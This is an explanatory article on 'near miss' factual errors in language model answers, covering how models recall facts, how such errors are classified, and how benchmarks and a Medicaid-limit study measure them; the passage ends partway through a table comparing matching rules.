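# Similar-but-wrong facts in language model answers: mechanisms, measurement and mitigation

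## How a language model recalls a fact

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it answers a question by producing the answer one small piece at a time. Its answer to a factual question is sometimes a near miss, meaning a false answer that is close to the true one in a way one can name. For example, a model asked for the city where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Chicago is also linked to Obama, who lived and worked there for years before his presidency. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives this example as an illustration, not as the logged output of a particular model. Knowing how models recall the correct answer helps explain how they could produce this error.

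### From text to an answer

A model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models used in much of the research below, each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A name can take several tokens (the first token of "Washington" may be "Wash"), so researchers studying recall often check only the first token of the answer.

For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a logit, a score for that token as the next piece of text. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

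$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Chicago" has a logit of 12.5, "Honolulu" has 12.0 and every other token has a far lower logit. Then "Chicago" has a probability of about 62% and "Honolulu" about 38%. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it would print "Chicago" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would print "Honolulu" nearly four times in ten. Either way, the new token is added to the text and the model runs again to produce the next one.

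Between the tokens and the logits sits a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J and 48 in the version of GPT-2 that researchers usually study. Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds two things to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions through several parallel units called heads. The term $m$ is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. The vector that each layer updates is called the residual stream, and its value at the last position after the final layer determines the logits.

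The stream is a sum, and the step that converts it to logits is close to linear, so researchers can apply that step to one layer's contribution alone and see which tokens' logits the contribution raises. They can also apply the step to the whole stream partway through the network, a technique called the logit lens. Much of what follows relies on these two methods and on switching parts of the network off.

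Training sets the weights, the numbers inside the attention and MLP layers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions. The model's parametric memory is whatever it can recall from its weights, without documents or search.

Research on factual recall usually reduces a fact to a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Obama, born in, Honolulu). The prompt contains the subject and relation, for instance "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and the model has to supply the object.

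### The three-step account

The standard starting account of what happens next comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they collected about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple".

In their account of the Obama prompt, early layers, mainly the MLPs, add many of Obama's attributes to the vector at the last token of his name. Information about the relation passes to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector and write it into the last position, where it becomes the answer. Later papers often describe the process slightly differently. In Cheang and colleagues' version, early layers enrich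 the subject's vector, attention in the middle layers carries the subject information to the last position, and the upper layers extract the attribute there. The two versions differ mostly on whether carrying the information and extracting the attribute are one operation or two.

To study the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token and looked at its 50 top-scoring tokens. In the later layers, close to half of these also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". But the lists also contained words that did not fit the subject. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". When the researchers cancelled the output of ten consecutive early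 MLP layers in GPT-2, the share of related words fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention instead reduced it by less than 30%.

Researchers traced how information moves through the model by blocking the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45% in earlier layers. This order suggests that the relation reaches the last position first and then determines what is extracted from the subject's vector.

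The extraction step has the weakest support of the three. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position. In those prompts, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's own vector favoured, so extraction involved real selection.

Attention lets a token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. When the subject comes before the relation, as in the Obama prompt, the model computes the vector at "Obama" without access to the later words about birth. The vector therefore has to carry a general set of attributes, most of which the question does not need.

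### What later work has changed

Findings from newer models are fairly consistent with enrichment. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. For the vast majority of correctly answered prompts, the right object ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one MLP output at the subject. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the MLP outputs at the subject favour that subject's attributes over those of other subjects.

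MLPs may not play this role in every model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, added noise to the subject and then restored one component at a time to see which brought back the right answer. In GPT and Llama models, the early MLP layers mattered most, as expected. In small Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. This result is somewhat uncertain, because severing those attention layers had little effect until the researchers used a stronger method. It also does not strictly conflict with the MLP enrichment in Qwen2.5-7B, which concerns what a layer writes, whereas this study measured how much the answer depends on the layer.

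Other researchers find a less tidy process than this account suggests. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes recall in Pythia-2.8b as the addition of several contributions. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads draw on the subject and raise the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others draw on the relation and raise the logits of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is. A third group does both, and MLPs also raise the logits of answers of the right type. The model answers "Italy" because all these contributions raise its logit, though most would not be enough alone. The subject heads also promote words that don't fit the relation. For example, one of them still promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

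In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers have to process the subject for the model to answer correctly. They ran prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and, at selected layers, replaced the activations for Merkel with those for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the overwritten layers were not needed. Across 2,000 prompts per model, the subject's vector was ready early, on average by about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. No single layer was enough, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. In about 80% of cases, a second, deeper set of layers could also produce the same answer. They call the popular idea that a fact sits in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They leave open whether a model uses the alternative sets of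 layers in normal operation or only when an experimenter forces it to.

More recent work qualifies this account for facts with more than one valid object. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single right answer until the prompt names a year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examined the effect of the year in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers took the subject's vector from a prompt with one year and inserted it into the same prompt with another year. This raised the logit of the first year's answer, lowered the logit of the second year's answer, and hardly changed the logits of answers for other years. Information about the year also reached the last position without passing through the subject, and the models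 used both routes for most prompts. On this view, a model recalls a fact by selecting among competing objects, and retrieving a single stored object is a special case.

The three steps are a reasonable first approximation, though researchers have revised the second step several times. They mostly describe how models produce correct answers to short prompts. The methods require access to a model's weights, and most of the detailed measurements come from open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the strongest current systems remain largely unexamined.

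### Many facts in one vector

If the vector at "Obama" holds dozens of attributes, and the same few thousand numbers must also represent every other subject, there may not be enough room to keep all the attributes separate. Researchers often assume that a model represents each feature, such as "is a city" or "plays basketball", as a direction in the space of possible vectors. A flat sheet of paper has two dimensions, so at most two arrows on it can be at right angles to each other. A third arrow must partly overlap with at least one of them.

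Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own direction. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five in a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

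Reading out a feature means measuring how far the stored vector points along that feature's arrow. For arrows of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1. Its two neighbours read about 0.31 and the two far features about −0.81, although all four are absent. A later step can set negative readings to zero and filter out small positive ones. The unwanted 0.31 is interference, the contribution of other stored items to a readout.

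The overlaps can be far smaller in real models, which have thousands of dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results on toy models.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) apply the idea directly to facts in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store $R$ relations for each of $N$ subjects using vectors whose dimension grows only as $R \log N$. Each subject's vector is a superposition of its attributes, and the MLP only selects the one that the relation calls for. In synthetic experiments, trained models learned solutions of this kind. When the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it returned an entirely new set of facts, so the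 MLP could not have been storing the old ones. The work is mostly theory and toy models, but it offers a serious alternative to the view that the MLP is a lookup table.

### Rare facts

A few facts appear in millions of documents, while a great many others, the "long tail", appear only once or a few times. Pretraining adjusts the weights slightly with each passage, so rare facts get far fewer adjustments than common ones.

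Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy varies with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, for example Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. People who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the sampled questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the number of documents is probably itself a cause.

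Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency and wrote 14,000 questions about famous and obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects.

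Those numbers are now out of date, and so is part of their interpretation. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model stores a fact and whether it can recall it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 85% of those from the most-viewed. In the strongest models they tested, most of the gap between rare and popular facts therefore came from recall rather than storage, at least for facts prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia.

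## What counts as a near miss

A near miss is a false answer that is close to a true one, so the question must have a true answer. The false answer may be true of something related, as with "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. It may also give a neighbouring value, or describe a real item with one detail wrong. An answer can count as a near miss however the model produced it and however confident the model was.

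### Four senses of "similar"

People use at least four criteria to call a wrong answer "similar" to the right one, and an answer can meet one but not another.

The weakest reason for calling a wrong answer a near miss is that it is of the right type. A model asked for the birthplace of a person it has no information about may answer "Portland", which is a city but has no other connection to the correct answer. Wrong answers are usually of the right type, so this criterion alone would make most of them near misses.

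A wrong answer can also be close to the truth in number or in meaning. Closeness in number is easy to check. One example in *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) gives the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, as 11777 instead of 11779. Closeness in meaning requires a measure, and Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, uses sentence encoders. These are networks that turn texts into vectors, so that texts with similar wording and topic point in similar directions. Marín argues that "Sydney" and "Canberra" are so close as answers about Australia's capital that the angles between vectors cannot show which one is true. Marín treats this as a working hypothesis because nobody has proved it for encoders in general.

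This kind of closeness can be superficial, because an answer can read like the truth and still get almost every fact wrong. Marín had a non-expert answer questions from memory, including one about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account. The non-expert invented a 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory withdrawals at 65. The answer still lies near the correct one because both use the vocabulary of personal finance.

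Third, the answer may be true of something related. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) compared models' answers with the income limits that US states set for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. For pregnancy coverage in Massachusetts, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 305% of the federal poverty level. That is far from the true limit of 205%, but it is the limit in both Missouri and West Virginia. An answer can also be close in meaning without being true of something related. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Murakami is close in meaning because he is a famous novelist, but he had not won the prize in any earlier year either.

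Finally, a wrong answer can count as a near miss because the model's associations with the subject produced it. Cheang and colleagues call such errors associated hallucinations. The answer alone cannot establish this cause. For example, "Chicago" might come from what the model has learned about Obama or from a general preference for large American cities. An associated answer can also be of the wrong type. In another example from *Beyond Math and Code*, Ella Fitzgerald's mother becomes "Height Fitzgerald". The surname presumably comes from the subject, but "Height" is not a first name.

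A wrong answer is a near miss if it is close to a particular fact in value or meaning, or if it is true of something related. Being the right type of answer is not enough. The definition also leaves out association, because that is a hypothesis to test by experiment.

### Kinds of near miss

Near misses differ in which part of the fact is wrong.

- **Wrong entity.** Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of Thomas Edison as inventor of the telephone, in place of Alexander Graham Bell.
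- **Wrong relation.** The entities belong together, but not in the way the answer states. Huang and colleagues' example is that Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved on earlier designs. A special case is the reversed relation, in which the buyer of a company becomes the company bought.
- **Wrong date.** Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, use the statement that the footballer Lionel Messi was born on June 12, 1987. He was born on June 24.
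- **Wrong value.** The 305% for Massachusetts is one.
- **Corrupted field in a real item.** A reference may have the right title but the wrong year or the wrong authors.

In a practical test from Mishra and colleagues, an error is the wrong-entity kind if changing a single entity would make the whole sentence true. The test is useful but too broad to define a near miss, because replacing "Portland" with the true birthplace would also correct that sentence.

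What the false content is true of is a separate matter. In a substitution, it is true of something else, as 305% is true of Missouri. Feng's framework makes this exact for facts that a rule sets. Each rule has four coordinates: a quantity $q$, a jurisdiction $j$, a time $t$ and a legal definition $d$. The function $G(q,j,t,d)$ gives the value that the rule sets. An answer $A$ to a question about $(Q,J,T,D)$ is correct if $A = G(Q,J,T,D)$. A wrong answer matches another rule if

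$$A = G(q,j,t,d) \quad \text{for some } (q,j,t,d) \neq (Q,J,T,D).$$

A substitution is the right answer to a similar question, such as one about another state or an earlier year. The coordinates that differ between the two questions describe the error.

A composite combines parts of several true facts into a description that matches nothing real. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a reference to a real paper called "MuSR". The reference leaves out two of the paper's authors, adds a real researcher who did not write it, and gives the venue as EMNLP 2023 instead of ICLR 2024.

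Some near misses are neither. The claim that Murakami won the Nobel Prize was not true in any other year, and a slip in one digit may produce a number that belongs to nothing. It can also be hard to tell a slip from a substitution. The false ZIP code for Ronkonkoma is one digit off, but it is also the real code for Port Jefferson, another place on Long Island.

### Errors of other kinds

An invention is not a near miss, because it has no true counterpart. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model's output includes the false claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The boundary is less clear for references. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found 100 false references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari classified 66 as complete inventions, 27 as mixtures of real and false details,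 and 4 as valid identifiers attached to the wrong paper. By that count, roughly three in ten were near misses. But Ansari classified them alone, and one of the "complete inventions" is a non-existent paper at a real conference. A sensible rule is to count a reference as a near miss only if it misdescribes a real item that one can identify.

Some false answers repeat a falsehood in the training text. Many people believe that Edison invented the light bulb, so a model that gives this answer may have accurately reproduced a misconception it was trained on. Ansari traced one apparently invented reference to an early version of another paper, which contained the same false entry. These answers can look exactly like near misses, and telling them apart requires checking the training data.

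An outdated answer was once true, and it is not a near miss if the model's training data ends before the fact changed. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked in late 2024 about the most recent Summer Olympics. The model answers Tokyo, although the Paris games have taken place, because its training data ends in September 2023. This answer correctly reflects that data. If the data had covered Paris, the same answer would be a near miss with the wrong date.

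Other answers that are close to the truth come from errors in reading or reasoning, not from a failure to recall a fact from the model's weights. Huang and colleagues describe a summary that puts the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when the supplied document puts it in the Great Lakes region. They also describe a solution that correctly reaches $2x = 8$ and then concludes that $x = 3$.

A vaguer answer may not be an error at all. "Hawaii" is true of Obama's birthplace, even if the question asked for a city.

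Sometimes the false detail is in the question. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", though they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. "Two" is the right number for the story, but their mistake is accepting Moses. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark by Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, includes a similar test for language models, which asks them to describe meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Any description of that meeting is an invention, because there is no true account that it could be close to.

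### Hard cases

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly gave 41% as Oklahoma's Medicaid income standard for parents in July 2025. That was Iowa's standard at the time. It was also Oklahoma's standard in 2018, and its 2022 standard under a different way of counting income. The answer is a substitution in each case, but it is unclear whether it has the wrong state, the wrong year, or the wrong year and counting method.

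Feng proves that when two sources give the same value, no analysis of the answer can show which one the model used. Suppose one model drew on Iowa's rule and another on Oklahoma's old one, and both answered 41%. A method that uses only the question, the answer and a table of rules has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same result. If it names a single source, it is wrong about at least one of the models. With the fullest records, more than half of the stable wrong answers in Feng's data matched two or more sources. "Substitution" can therefore describe an answer, but, as Feng also notes in *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026), a match with another state does not prove that the model retrieved that state's value.

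Near misses are defined by the answer, so a model that knows nothing about a person can produce one by guessing. A guess that happens to name a neighbouring town is a near miss, while one that happens to name the right city is not, because the answer is true, even though the model was guessing both times. A count of near misses will therefore include some answers that were close only by chance.

When a fact is disputed, an answer can be judged a near miss only against a stated source. Some measurements make the Amazon longer than the Nile, so a grader has to decide in advance which to accept. Ravichander and colleagues choose one source of truth for each task and acknowledge that another choice could change the verdict. Liu and colleagues say that any evaluator should state what counts as true, what information the model could see, and which source prevails when sources conflict.

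Whether a partly true answer is a near miss depends on what it claims. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote the novel "Good Omens". If a model is asked who wrote it and answers "Terry Pratchett", the answer is incomplete, and graders may reasonably differ over whether to accept it. The answer "Terry Pratchett alone" is false, and it is a near miss because it gets one detail of a real item wrong.

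### How existing taxonomies treat these errors

Researchers had sorted false answers in many ways before anyone singled out near misses, and most of the resulting categories cut across them.

Huang and colleagues separate factuality errors, which conflict with the world or cannot be verified, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own earlier statements. Near misses from memory are factuality errors, mostly in the subgroup called factual contradiction. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides that subgroup into factual recall errors, where a single fact is incorrect, and factual inference errors, which can be confusions between people, periods or events. Near misses could fall under either, and the paper's detector often labelled both kinds as no error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio,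 2025) comes closest to recognising composites, because it lists "amalgamated hallucinations" separately from incorrect facts.

Bang and colleagues instead define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treat factuality as a separate question about truth. Under this definition, the outdated Olympics answer is false but not a hallucination, and the same applies to any false claim that some part of the training data supports. The distinction is hard to apply because most developers do not publish their training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in.

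Ravichander and colleagues also classify errors by what the training data contained. In a Type A error, the data contained the correct fact. In a Type B error, it contained the false claim, or a true one that the model took out of context. In a Type C error, it contained neither the correct fact nor the false claim. An error can be both Type A and Type B, because a collection of web pages may include accurate reports that Obama was born in Hawaii along with conspiracy theories that he was born in Kenya.

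The researchers applied this scheme to several older models. They asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, when none had. When Llama models named a senator anyway, the senator's real college was commonly in C4, a public collection of web text, which suggests Type A. The questions named a college, which may have encouraged these errors. Type B was common when models named software packages that do not exist. Of 29 such packages that Llama-3-70B named, 21 appeared in C4. Some of the names that models gave were those of components of other packages, so these errors were substitutions. Near misses therefore occur in both types, and we can't tell from the type how the model used the data. For most of these models, the corpora were also only the researchers' best guess at the training data.

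In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify errors by whether the model gives the right answer when they vary the question's wording, the instructions and the sampling settings without adding hints. The content of the error doesn't matter. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, using the term much more broadly than psychologists do. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. If none is correct but at least one expresses uncertainty, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

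In tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with ten paraphrases, 62% of errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions invited the model to say that it did not know, the share of confabulations fell to 4%. A weakness of the test is that a single lucky guess can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion. Luck may explain some of the semantic illusions, since the models answered the median question in that group correctly under only 13 to 17% of the paraphrases.

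The table shows where "Chicago" would fall as an answer about Obama's birthplace.

| Taxonomy | What decides the category | Category of "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Whether the answer conflicts with the world or with the prompt | Factual contradiction, entity error |
| Mishra and colleagues | Which edit would repair the statement | Entity error |
| Xu and colleagues | How the answer departs from known facts or the input | Factual recall error |
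| Bang and colleagues | Consistency with the training data or the input | Extrinsic hallucination (inconsistent with the training data) |
| Ravichander and colleagues | What the training data contained | Type A, and also B if some page gives Chicago |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether rewording brings out the right answer | Semantic illusion or confabulation |

### The dispute over the word

According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers once used "hallucination" to mean output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation research, it came to mean any content that the document did not support, even if true. With general-purpose models, its meaning widened again to cover false statements of almost any kind.

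The software developer Simon Willison quotes Mike Caulfield, a specialist in checking online claims, who calls the word "hallucination" "nearly worthless". Caulfield would reserve it for claims made up from nothing, which would exclude most near misses. Willison met a similar objection after he applied the word to a false announcement of a sequel to the film "Encanto" in a Google summary. He conceded that this was not a classic hallucination, because the claim came from a fan-fiction page.

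"Confabulation" is a popular alternative, but researchers already use it in incompatible ways. In medicine it means filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intending to deceive, which seems to suit near misses well. Marín reserves it for answers outside the range of plausible ones, such as invented institutions. In *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific answers, an "entity confabulation" is an answer in which the researchers have replaced correct entities with wrong ones. Answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia is therefore not a confabulation for Marín, but could be one in *ReFACT*. For Kim and colleagues, it depends on how the model responds when someone rewords the question.

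Liu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to replace the term "hallucination" and would rather make people define it. They reserve it for false beliefs about the world, so a bad plan based on correct beliefs is an error but not a hallucination. Kim and colleagues want to restrict the term to confident errors, but only 35% of the research papers they audited defined it as a confident or plausible error. The word "error" avoids these disputes, but it covers wrong arithmetic and fabrications as well as near misses.

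## How near misses are measured

Most tests of factual knowledge report accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't distinguish among wrong answers, so a model loses the same mark for saying Obama was born in Chicago as for saying he was born in Portland. To count near misses, researchers have to examine each wrong answer and work out what it matches.

### Short-answer tests

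SimpleQA, a 2024 test, consists of 4,326 questions with answers of one to three words. A grader compares each answer with a single reference answer. Feng notes that such tests score all wrong answers alike, regardless of their content.

AA-Omniscience, a newer test of the same general kind, also measures how readily a model guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The revised version of October 2026 has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Models answer each question once, in their own words and without tools, under the rules in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

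An answer can be correct, incorrect or partial, and a model can also decline to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, and it is easily mistaken for the share of the model's answers that are false. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, gives 5 partial answers and declines 15, its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, although only 20% of the questions received a false answer. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The company therefore also reports accuracy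 and a net score, which runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many correct answers as incorrect ones.

The table gives recent rates on the revised test. The figures for the two GPT-6.2 models come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Date of figure |
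|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | November 17, 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% | November 17, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | October 28, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 50% | October 28, 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | October 28, 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | October 28, 2026 |

A model that knows a great deal can still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on this test, after Claude Fable 5.2, but the highest rate in the table. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and has a rate of 11%, so it gets only about 5% of all questions wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and rate of 50% imply that it gets about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, which is roughly 500 false answers. The published scores do not show how many of those are near misses.

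Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have the same rate, but their errors may differ, as an invented example shows. Two models each take a ten-question test, get six right, decline two and get two wrong, so both have a rate of 50%. The first model makes two near misses, answering that Obama was born in Chicago and that Lionel Messi was born on June 12, 1987, which has the right month and year. The second model answers Portland and March 3, 1962, which are not near misses.

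For the same reason, a falling rate does not show that near misses have fallen as much. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model might have learned to decline mainly when it has no information about the subject, which would remove its wildest guesses but leave most of its near misses.

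### Tracing wrong answers to their source

In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng examines what language models' wrong answers match. Medicaid income limits suit this purpose because every US state has its own and an official data book lists them all, so a researcher can look up any wrong number. Each question asked for one limit in one state as of July 2025, and the wording was identical except for the state, across all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

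Feng asked 153 questions about three quantities: the highest limit for pregnancy coverage, the highest limit for infants under one, and the standard for parents and other caretakers. All are percentages of the federal poverty level. Under the eligibility rules, income worth five percentage points is not counted. This is called the "disregard", and because of it the same limit can appear in print as 200% or 205%. Feng asked for the limits with the disregard for pregnancy and infants, and without it for parents.

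The correct values came from the data book of MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. Feng checked the pregnancy and infant values against tables from KFF, a health policy organisation, and 101 of 102 matched. There was no second source available to check how MACPAC converts the parent standards from dollars to percentages.

The two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered from parametric memory, without tools and with little or no reasoning. Each received every question twice, in separate requests. A program then went through the following list in order and put each answer in the first category that fitted:

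1. The program cannot read the answer.
2. The answer is correct.
3. It is the correct limit in the other form, with the disregard wrongly added or left out.
4. It is a value that the same state had in an earlier data book, from 2018 to 2024.
5. It is a standard federal figure (100%, 133% or 138%).
6. It is another state's current value, in either form.
7. It matches nothing in the records.

The order matters because many numbers fit more than one category. An answer counts as another state's value only if neither the records of the state in the question nor the federal figures explain it. Feng called an error reproducible if the model gave the same wrong number both times. Answers in the third category did not count as errors for this purpose.

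Feng also pre-registered the study, fixing the wording, the table of correct values, the categories, the number of repeats and the main analyses before collecting the data. This matters in a study of matches because a researcher who chooses the matching rule after seeing the answers can make the count larger or smaller. Feng also set out in advance what would justify continuing, which was either at least eight reproducible other-state answers from a model other than Claude, making up at least 10% of its reproducible errors, or a significant result on a separate "leakage" test. Feng had used Claude while designing the study, so the published Claude results come from a new run. Feng specified the comparison of stricter and looser matching rules later, after the GPT run but before the new Claude run.

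Both models answered 48 to 68% of the pregnancy and infant questions correctly, but only 21 to 28% of the parent questions. GPT-5.6 Sol reproducibly gave another state's value for 25 of the 153 questions, accounting for 40% of its 62 reproducible errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10 questions, accounting for 20% of its 51 reproducible errors. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's other-state answers concerned pregnancy and infants. For example, it gave New York's 405% as New Mexico's limit for infants. In the parent questions, out-of-date values were the most common reproducible error for both models. Many parent standards are fixed in dollars, so their percentage equivalents change every year and there are more old values to confuse with the current one.

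The gap between 25 and 10 does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is more prone to this error. Its two answers agreed on 93% of the questions, while Claude's agreed on 77%, and a model that changes its answer has fewer reproducible errors of every kind. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at temperature 0 (effectively greedy decoding), and Feng could not change Claude's setting. When Feng counted every question where either answer matched another state, the totals were 34 and 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

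### How the matching rule changes the count

Claude's answer of 41% for Oklahoma's parent standard, one of the hard cases described earlier, matches both Oklahoma's own 2018 standard and Iowa's standard. The program records it as an out-of-date value because it checks the fourth category before the sixth. A simple search for matching states would count it as a substitution from Iowa.

Claude also gave Indiana's limit for pregnancy coverage as 218%. Indiana had no such value in any year from 2018 to 2025, and 218% is not a federal figure, so the program goes on to the sixth category, values from other states, and matches the figure to Kentucky. The answer still counts as a substitution from another state, but perhaps not from Kentucky, because New York's limit is also 218% without the disregard.

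Feng repeated the count under four rules, from the loosest to the strictest. All of the figures are reproducible answers out of 153 questions.

| When a wrong answer counts as another state's | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever it equals another state's value | 37 | 47 |
| Unless it is the asked state's value in the other form, or in one of three data-book editions | 16 | 32 |
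| Unless any edition from 2018 to 2024 explains it (the main rule) | 10 | 25 |
| Unless it appears anywhere in the asked state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

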